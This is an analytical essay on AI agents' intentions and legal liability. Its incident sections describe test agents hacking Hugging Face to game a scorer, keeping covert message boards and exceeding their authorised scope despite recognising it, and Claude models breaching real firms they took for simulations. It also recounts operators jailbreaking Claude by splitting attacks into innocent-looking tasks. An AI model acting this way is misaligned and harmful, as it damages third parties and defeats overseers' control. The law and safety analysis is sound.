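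Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI had not installed an automated check on how each flag was obtained, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that there would be such a check, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Some targeted Hugging Face to find records of other test runs that would reveal how the scoring worked. Between 10 and 13 July, they used flaws in Hugging Face's software and login details that people had left exposed on the internet to gain extensive control of its systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

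To find out what the agents were after, METR had other AI models sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. This revised an earlier report in Fortune (2026) that the models had been looking for answers. The revision is tentative because METR's staff did not have time to check the classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent could want old records for either purpose.

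METR's evidence points against Fortune's further claim that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user "only authorizes target server". One agent refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its unauthorised access. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). These objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent that recognised the attack was out of scope continued because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

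Words such as "hoped" and "concluded" here describe the text a model produces while it works, which may not accurately record why it acts. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI's offices and far more transcripts than they could read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to review them, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR therefore warns that its account may be too charitable to the agents.

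### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. This fairly describes the company's aims, and no published evidence suggests anyone there wanted the break-in. But the company had some warning. In May, an internal team noticed that agents in training runs had left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

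A week later the agents overloaded the internal service and it failed. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. Staff took it offline, closed the security holes they had found and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

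Under the *Model Penal Code*, these facts could support a finding of negligence. Recklessness would be harder to establish because it requires that someone was aware of the particular risk. The staff on call in June knew that agents were probing a network inside OpenAI, but that is a different risk from an attack on another company. Those who restarted the tests in July had taken precautions, although inadequate ones. Knowledge was also spread across teams, and according to OpenAI, the incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

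This chronology comes from OpenAI, whose own conduct is in question, and METR did not examine how well the company responded. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

### Breaches by models that took real systems for simulations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), so such events were rare. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

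Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that three different models were responsible, and that all of them wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. Like a security tester who means to attack a copy of a network but enters the wrong range of addresses, they intended to break into a system, as the testers had asked, but were mistaken about which one it was. Most of the agents at Hugging Face did not make this mistake. In Google DeepMind's categories, the attack on Hugging Face looks like misalignment, while Anthropic's three cases are closer to mistakes.

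In the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the Anthropic breaches to a "malfunction" resulting from misconfigured test environments. This explanation is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, but a person classifying the incident could easily have chosen the same word. The word fits poorly because the models performed the kind of attack that the testers wanted to measure, and the fault lay in how people had set up the test.

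### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic had reported a campaign in which people did intend the harm, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, a programming tool, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a handful of decision points in each operation.

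The operators split the attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. According to its instructions, the model was helping to protect the organisations it was attacking. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the people had a legitimate aim, and the agents recognised that they were exceeding it.

| Event | Provider's aim | Tester's or user's aim | Model's apparent aim |
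|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | To sell a programming tool | To steal information from the targets | To complete tasks that the operators presented as defensive tests |
| Three breaches in Anthropic's tests, April to July 2026 | To measure hacking ability | The same, in a simulated setting | To break into systems that it took to be simulated |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | To measure hacking ability | The same company ran the test and wanted attacks on the test targets only | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, by means it often recognised as out of scope |

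The espionage campaign is misuse on any definition. Anthropic's three breaches are accidents in the ordinary sense, because neither the people nor the models meant to attack a real organisation. The Hugging Face attack fits neither description. No person misused the models, but hundreds of agents worked for days to get into another company's systems, so it is hard to call the attack an accident unless only human aims count.

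This affects prevention as well as labels. When OpenAI closed one route out of the test environment in early July, agents found another within days. A faulty part does not adapt to a repair in this way. A company that expects an accident will repair the known hole, while one that expects a persistent opponent will assume there are more and watch for attempts to find them.

### A functional test of intention

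Whether the agents *intended* the break-in depends on what intention is. Some computer scientists define it without reference to consciousness or feelings. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone who performs an action intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this and proposes a slightly different test. An agent intended an outcome of its chosen action if an alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent, had the alternative been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

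Case B can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The agent can either break into the server or hand in the report without the missing figures. A complete report is worth 10 points to it and an incomplete one 4. Breaking in costs 1 point of effort and causes an outage, which the agent foresees with certainty and counts as a loss of 3. Breaking in is therefore worth 10 − 1 − 3 = 6, and leaving the figures out is worth 4, so the agent breaks in. The test then gives it each outcome for free and recalculates the value of not breaking in:

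| Outcome guaranteed without a break-in | Value of not breaking in | Value of breaking in | Did the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing figures | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Access to the server, and so to the figures | 10 | 6 | Yes, as a means |
| The outage | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 | No |

The agent intended to get the figures, because it would have had no reason to break in if it already had them. It did not intend the outage, because it would still have wanted the figures if it had known the outage would happen anyway. Intent in this sense matches purpose in the *Model Penal Code*, while the agent's certainty about the outage corresponds to knowledge. Ward and colleagues make the same point about wider legal uses of "intent". Their test captures what lawyers call direct intent and leaves out side effects, even almost certain ones.

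The simple version of the test fails when an agent has several reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who plants a bomb under a table where two people will have lunch and wants both dead. He would still plant it if either victim were certain to die anyway, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. They solve this by considering sets of outcomes. If guaranteeing both deaths would remove his reason to act, but guaranteeing only one would not, he intended both. Most of the agents at Hugging Face expressed more than one motive, so an investigator would need this version of the test.

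The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is a different job at the same pay. An investigator might therefore reach a different answer about the attack on Hugging Face when comparing it with giving up on the test than when comparing it with an attack on some other company.

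The two definitions differ on outcomes that an agent cannot control. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a recommendation algorithm tries to keep a person watching. The person sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, they show, the algorithm intends the viewing only when the person is asleep, although it did not cause the person to fall asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this because an agent can intend only what it believes it influences. Their definition also depends on the agent's beliefs, which matters for the agents in OpenAI's test. Those agents acted to defeat a check that did not exist, and such a false belief does not make an action less intentional.

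### Testing for intention from the outside

Because nobody can read a points table off a large language model, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which the tester guarantees the outcome in the real environment and observes whether the system changes what it does. They tried it on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, the model intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

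Another of their trials gave a much less plausible result. GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make an explosive into English, but refused when the user made the same request and added that they already knew how to make it. A naive use of the test implies that GPT-4 intended the first translation to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. It more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can attribute intent to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat, for example, would pass a crude version of the test because it stops heating once the room is warm. They also acknowledge that the definition is better suited to systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

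The obvious experiment would be to give the agents in the Hugging Face attack the scorer's code at the start and see whether they still attacked. METR could not run this experiment on the main model because it lacked access, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either. One episode offers weak evidence instead. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test targets, and it seemed to lose interest once other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

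METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 incidents in which the big developers' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from a test or fabricated results.

### The view that models intend nothing

Many researchers avoid this vocabulary. Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's warning against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to AI systems. The concern is that these words imply a whole human psychology, when the evidence may show only that a system produces different kinds of text in slightly different situations. An agent's written statement that an attack is out of scope might resemble what a guilty person would write without reflecting anything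 that works like a guilty mind.

The legal version of the objection applies whatever happens inside a model, because criminal law uses intention to decide whom to condemn and punish, and to warn people in advance. A model has no liberty or property to lose, and a company can delete it and train another. Lawyers can accept every calculation in Ward and colleagues' test and still deny that it shows the kind of intention a criminal court needs. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from a similar premise when they describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions".

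Defenders of a functional definition can answer that the law already attributes intentions to companies, which have no minds either. The comparison is limited, because courts usually attribute to a company the state of mind of a human employee. The functional definition is more useful for prediction. If an agent breaks into a server as a means to a goal, blocking one route will probably lead it to try another, and giving it what it needs may remove the danger. Neither is likely if the break-in is an unwanted side effect. An engineer can use these predictions without deciding whether the model deserves blame.

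Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also separate blame from intention. In their model, the degree of blame for a bad outcome is the amount by which an action raised its probability compared with an alternative, reduced if the alternative would have been costly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that restarting the tests on 7 July raised the chance of a break-in from zero to 30 per cent, and that the cost of a longer pause would reduce the blame by a fifth. OpenAI's degree of blame would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it did not intend the break-in. The calculation can also use a probability that the company did not have in mind. A doctor who fails to read a warning about a drug should answer for the risk the warning would have shown, and the same could apply to a company that overlooks its own alarms.

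### The mental element in computer crime

Computer crime statutes leave a gap here because they require a guilty state of mind in a person. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The Act's offences concerning damage require different states of mind. One requires the offender to cause the damage intentionally. Another requires intentional access, but the damage need only be reckless. A third requires only intentional access that results in damage and loss, whatever the offender expected.

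Liability under the Act therefore depends more on whether a person intended the unauthorised access than on whether they intended the damage. In 1991, a US appeals court applied an earlier version this way to Robert Morris, a student who had released a self-copying program that disabled computers across the early internet. Morris had wanted to expose weak security and misjudged how fast the program would spread. The court upheld his conviction because the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

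Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's testers launched agents to enter targets that belonged to the test. On the published facts, no employee intended access to Hugging Face, and the Act requires more than carelessness about access. The agents did aim at access, but the Act applies to "whoever" does the forbidden thing, a word that federal law extends to companies and other associations but not to software. Respondeat superior, which makes employers liable for their employees' acts, does not apply either, because an AI agent is not an employee. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign have no such defence, because they intended the access and using a model to get it does not excuse them.

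The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leaves a similar gap. Its basic offence requires intent to secure access to a program or data and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Under functional definitions of intent and knowledge, many of the agents at Hugging Face would come close to meeting both requirements, because they sought access as a means to an end and wrote that they had no permission. But the Act refers to a person, and no person at OpenAI is known to have had both the intent and the knowledge. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by considering what crime the model's conduct would be if a human had done it, but that clause defines a risk and does not create an offence.

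A company could lose this protection if it knowingly let a break-in continue. If OpenAI had watched its agents enter Hugging Face's systems and let them continue for the sake of the test results, its staff would have known that further unauthorised access was practically certain, and a prosecutor could argue that they had adopted it as their own. The published chronology does not show this. OpenAI reports that it found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, a week after the last access, and that it informed Hugging Face and began to contain the agents the same day.

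Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and that the breach was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure. Delangue's statement does not settle whether OpenAI committed an offence, because the basic US offence requires intent to access but not malice.

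Anthropic took a different position on its own three cases, saying it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although the test environments involved an outside partner. It thereby committed to fixing the problem without admitting to a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets some victims sue for compensation, but they must show a violation of the Act, including the required intent, and the Act expressly excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A company in Hugging Face's position that wanted compensation for carelessness would have to rely on general negligence law or product liability.

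## Product liability: from intended use to foreseeable use

Product liability is the law that makes companies pay for injuries their products cause. It might not help Hugging Face, because it mostly applies to things a company has sold, and most of the agents in the July 2026 attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. It matters more for released models. Liability today rarely depends on what the maker wanted, but American courts once gave great weight to the use the maker intended.

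### Two car crashes

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit majority held that the "intended purpose of an automobile does not include its participation in collisions", even if the manufacturer can foresee them. Roy Evans was killed at an intersection when another car hit his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon from the left and its side collapsed. The car had an X-shaped frame without side rails, and his estate argued that General Motors should have fitted them. The majority dismissed the claim, reasoning that General Motors also knew that people sometimes drive into water, yet nobody thought it had to fit pontoons. It said the legislature should decide whether cars must be safe to crash in.

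Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and he thought manufacturers owed buyers reasonable protection against foreseeable accidents that a careful driver cannot avoid. He also quoted an advertisement that praised the side rails of the 1959 Oldsmobile, another General Motors car, for the extra protection they gave in a side impact.

Two years later, the Eighth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). A head-on collision had driven the steering mechanism of a Chevrolet Corvair into Erling Larsen's head. He claimed that the design of the steering had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors again argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars.

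The Eighth Circuit called this view of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". People use cars to travel on roads, which leads to collisions. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point involved in an accident that injures or kills someone. A manufacturer that knows this cannot defend itself by saying that it doesn't intend its cars to crash. But the court did not require manufacturers to build a crash-proof car "or even one that floats on water", and Larsen still had to prove that the design was negligent.

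In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, General Motors knew that some of its cars would crash, but this was not its purpose. The *Evans* majority treated the lack of purpose as decisive, while the *Larsen* judges thought foresight was enough to create a duty. Most American courts followed *Larsen*, and the Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* in 1977. An AI provider that sells a chatbot for office work is in a similar position if it can foresee that people will ask the chatbot about drug doses.

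### Strict liability and the design test

Section 402A of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, had already gone further than *Larsen*. Under this section, a business that sells a product whose defect makes it unreasonably dangerous must pay for the physical harm that results, even if it took all possible care. This rule, known as strict liability, is usually justified on the grounds that a buyer cannot inspect the factory, while the seller can prevent many defects and spread the cost of the rest across its prices.

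Even under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product that is safe for normal handling is not defective under section 402A. New Jersey's highest court illustrated this with the example of someone who uses a knife as a toothpick and complains that it is sharp.

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, completed in 1997, divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings, to which a similar test of foreseeable risk applies.

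In a manufacturing-defect case, the maker's intention matters only because the court compares the finished item with its intended design. In a design-defect case, the claimant challenges the design itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra safety check would cost a provider $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 5 to 2 per cent. The check would prevent an expected loss of 0.03 × $50 million = $1.5 million a year, so a design without it would be hard to defend, whatever the provider intended.

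Although this design test is nominally a form of strict liability, it is close to negligence in practice because it compares the product with what a reasonable designer would have made. Some states instead use a test based on what an ordinary consumer would expect. The distinction between manufacturing and design defects is also awkward for AI. Every copy of a model is normally identical, so a dangerous tendency will usually be a matter of design, but the developers may never have chosen it and may be unable to identify which part of the design produced it.

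### When someone else intends the harm

Courts have been far more reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable when somebody deliberately turns its product into a weapon than when the product is involved in an accident, as most collisions are. In February 1993, terrorists detonated a bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. They had made it partly from fertiliser ingredients, and the centre's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued the manufacturers. The Third Circuit decided the appeal in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999).

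The Port Authority alleged that an inventor had patented a way to make ammonium nitrate non-detonable in 1968, by adding five to ten per cent of another fertiliser at little extra cost, and that anyone could use the method for free from 1985. Protesters had bombed a University of Wisconsin building with ammonium nitrate more than twenty years before the attack on the World Trade Center, and several European countries had restricted such products. This looks like a strong case under the design test because the danger was known and there was a cheap alternative.

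The Third Circuit assumed that all these allegations were true but still upheld the dismissal of the claim before trial. One reason was that the manufacturers had sold raw materials that were not explosive in themselves, and had no control over what buyers did with them. Another was that a manufacturer has no duty to prevent a criminal use "entirely foreign" to the product's purpose. New Jersey law does hold manufacturers responsible for objectively foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that the industry could reasonably have anticipated from its general experience. But the judges found that a few scattered bombings over several decades had made the attack only a remote or theoretical possibility. Some manufacturers knew of the earlier bombings, but the court held that this did not matter because it showed only what they personally foresaw.

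The court also found that the terrorists' conduct was a superseding cause. A superseding cause comes between a defendant's fault and the harm, and is independent enough that the law no longer attributes the harm to the defendant. Under Oklahoma's version of the rule, as set out by the Tenth Circuit (2000), the later event must be unforeseeable and must directly cause the injury, completely independently of the original breach.

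The Tenth Circuit had already applied the idea in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a case about the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. The attack killed 168 people, according to LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*. In a passage that the Third Circuit quoted with approval, the court held that the bombers' conduct was unforeseeable, independent of what the ammonium nitrate suppliers had done, and "adequate by itself" to cause the injuries. The claim against the suppliers therefore failed.

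The bomber's intent matters here, even though the manufacturer's does not, because it makes the intervening act look more independent. But intent alone does not break the chain of causation, or the courts would not have needed to discuss foreseeability. Foreseeability does not fully explain the results either, since the Tenth Circuit called the Oklahoma City attack unforeseeable even though it came two years after the one in New York. The New Jersey courts are more open about the policy choice and say that the existence of a duty depends on fairness as well as foreseeability.

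New York's courts have sometimes refused to impose a duty even when they accepted that a crime was foreseeable. The Third Circuit relied on a case in which a consumer died after someone put cyanide into Tylenol painkiller capsules. A criminal had tampered with Tylenol in the same way four years earlier, and the family argued that solid caplets would have been harder to poison. The court in that case held that a manufacturer has no duty to design its product to thwart criminal tampering.

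An AI provider could cite all these cases, but its position is weaker than the fertiliser companies'. Terrorists had to process the fertiliser before it was dangerous, whereas a model may carry out much of an attack without modification. Developers also publish evidence of misuse, as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign of 2025, which makes the next attack easier for the industry to anticipate. A provider that runs a model on its own servers keeps control after the sale, so it can watch for attacks and change the model. A provider that lets people download its model has less control, so its position is closer to the fertiliser companies'.

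### Liability for helping a wrongdoer

A victim can also claim that the company helped the wrongdoer. This is secondary liability, and it usually does require a culpable state of mind, because the company is accused of contributing to someone else's wrong rather than, as in a defect case, of selling an unsafe product. Without that requirement, a telephone company might be liable for every fraud its customers arrange by phone.

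In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their services and, according to the family, did too little to remove them. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and the companies had treated the group's supporters much like their other users.

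The court applied similar reasoning in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers knew certain dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through the same distribution system. The judges unanimously held that this did not plausibly amount to aiding the illegal sales, because someone who aids a crime must want it to succeed, not merely be indifferent. Mexico had to argue aiding and abetting because a 2005 statute protects gun manufacturers from most claims over criminal misuse. The statute allows some claims for defective design, but if a criminal fired the gun deliberately, it treats the crime as the sole legal cause of the harm. Congress thus wrote a strong version of the superseding cause rule into law for the gun industry but has passed no such statute for AI.

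*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, is the most recent of these rulings. Music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally. They argued that Cox kept those customers for their subscription fees, though it cut off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

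The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, disagreed with the reasoning and thought the law should leave room for other forms of secondary liability. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, takes the same view in *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

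Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* identifies potential implications for generative AI. On the court's reasoning, a provider that merely knows some customers use its model to copy songs would not be liable for contributing to their infringement, but a provider that built its model for that purpose could be, because the service would be tailored to infringement. The comparison with Cox, the internet provider in the case, is limited because an internet provider carries other people's files, whereas a model produces the infringing song itself. A copyright owner might therefore accuse the AI provider of direct infringement, which does not require intent.

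### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) replaces one from 1985. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. It does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale and the relevant cybersecurity requirements, among other circumstances. A recital extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the behaviour of children. This resembles the AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable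 misuse" but seems less likely to cover crime, since a claimant would probably struggle to argue that using a chatbot for extortion is reasonable.

The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also helps people who cannot explain what went wrong inside a complicated product. A court must presume a defect if, for example, the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. The manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, although member states may restrict this defence.

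The directive treats victims of third-party acts more favourably than the American fertiliser cases do. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. For example, if a burglar uses a security flaw in a smart lock to enter and wreck a flat, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the tenant by blaming the burglar, though it may try to recover money from him. The claimant must first show that the product was defective, so the rule is easier to apply when a criminal exploits a flaw in the victim's own software than when he uses a model that works well to attack someone else's.

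The directive entitles natural persons to compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used professionally. A recital adds that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive. The rejected applicants in Case E would therefore have to rely on other laws, even if they could prove that the hiring model was defective.

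Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. If a member state misses the deadline, people generally cannot rely on the directive directly in a claim against a private company.

### AI as a product in American courts

American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that this made strict liability largely unavailable, so a claimant had to prove negligence and tie it to a specific human error. In recent AI cases, courts have not rejected that approach outright, but they increasingly treat it as incomplete.

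The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas and expression in the conversations. The judge later refused to certify the decision for an early appeal. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

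A chatbot's design will be hard to separate from its expression, since the design is visible mainly in what the chatbot writes. If a chatbot keeps a distressed teenager talking by agreeing with everything he writes, a claimant will call the agreement a design choice, while the company will defend it as speech.

OpenAI faces similar claims. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old allege that ChatGPT's design contributed to their son's suicide, and they sue in strict liability as well as negligence. OpenAI's answer that the boy misused the product resembles General Motors' argument in *Larsen*. If a court follows *Larsen*, the terms of use will not be decisive, and the parties will have to argue whether OpenAI should have expected teenagers in distress to use ChatGPT as he did.

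An earlier suit shows that a claimant can lose even when negligence is enough to establish fault. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist received ChatGPT output falsely stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found, among other things, that the journalist had not believed the output and that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be negligent.

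### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would extend product law's approach to much of the rest of the law. Many rules, including parts of defamation, copyright and criminal law, depend on what the person who caused the harm intended. AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do, so a company that replaces its staff with software might escape those rules altogether.

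They propose two remedies, neither of which imposes duties or liability on the AI program itself. First, the law should presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a rule would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program should have to act reasonably. If the law already demands more, as it does of a trustee managing someone else's money, using an AI program should not lower the standard.

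Ayres and Balkin first explain why the law is often more lenient towards people. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker had some awareness of how others would take his words. A purely objective test might have deterred other people from lawful speech. This reason for leniency does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

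Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that invents a criminal record for a real person. American law lets public figures win a defamation case only if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and neither description fits a model. Ayres and Balkin would therefore compare the model to a defectively designed product instead of a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, test the model, filter dangerous output and keep the system up to date. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse a poor design. The designers would also be responsible for foreseeable misuse, since some people will certainly use a model to defame others. The ordinary defamation rules would still largely apply to the person who writes the prompt, because that person has intentions.

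Gervais and Nay reply that the lack of a human mind is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because legal intent has never depended only on a person's inner state. In a well-known 1954 contract case, a man who claimed he had sold his farm as a joke still had to give it up, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Statutes also allow electronic agents to form contracts that no human reviews, with the decision to deploy the system supplying the intent. Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts use a list of factors to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind it. They support this with experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal as one method after another failed.

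The two articles are closer than their titles suggest. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as denying that AI can have intentions, but Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions where necessary, and both articles oppose making the AI system itself legally responsible. They differ on whether a court should look for signs that an agent was pursuing a goal. Gervais and Nay have the better argument for some agents, because presuming that a program intends every foreseeable consequence erases the useful distinction between what an agent does as a means to its goal and what it merely foresees. In Case B, the agent broke in to get its figures and only foresaw the outage.

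Ayres and Balkin's argument about liberty also has a weakness, because the companies that would pay damages do respond to the threat of them. A provider that is liable for every careless falsehood about a senator might stop its model from discussing senators. They answer that looking at defamation law from the listener's side doesn't change it, but that doesn't show that listeners would lose little. Their proposal is easiest to accept for compensation, because in criminal law it could expose people to punishment for ordinary carelessness.

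O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws, because agents that can do computer work as well as human experts could also break the law in ways that endanger life and liberty. If developers can reliably build law-following agents, a claimant in a defect case could cite them as the reasonable alternative design.

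### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, the criminal uses a general-purpose model to extort money from several hundred companies. A claim that the provider helped him would probably fail under *Taamneh* and *Cox*, because the provider forbade attacks and did not tailor the model to them. A design claim has better prospects. The provider's own tests had shown that the model could carry out such attacks, so it would be hard to argue that they were unforeseeable. And if the model carried out most of the attack, the criminal's conduct was not completely independent of the product. But a court that followed the New York cases could still find no duty to frustrate crime. Even if a court did find a duty, the victims might recover little, since American courts generally do not allow product claims for purely financial loss and the EU directive does not compensate companies.

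Case B, where an agent breaks into a server to finish a report, involves no human criminal whose conduct could count as a superseding cause. The provider might argue that the agent's unexpected decision was itself the superseding cause. This should fail, because the product works by having the agent make decisions. A better defence would be that nobody could have predicted this particular break-in. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law and autonomous agents, argues that excusing developers because the path to the harm was novel or obscure misallocates responsibility. The argument is persuasive if the general kind of harm was predictable, and after the events of July 2026 any provider would struggle to claim that agents never break into other people's systems. The firm that let the agent work unsupervised might also be liable for negligence.

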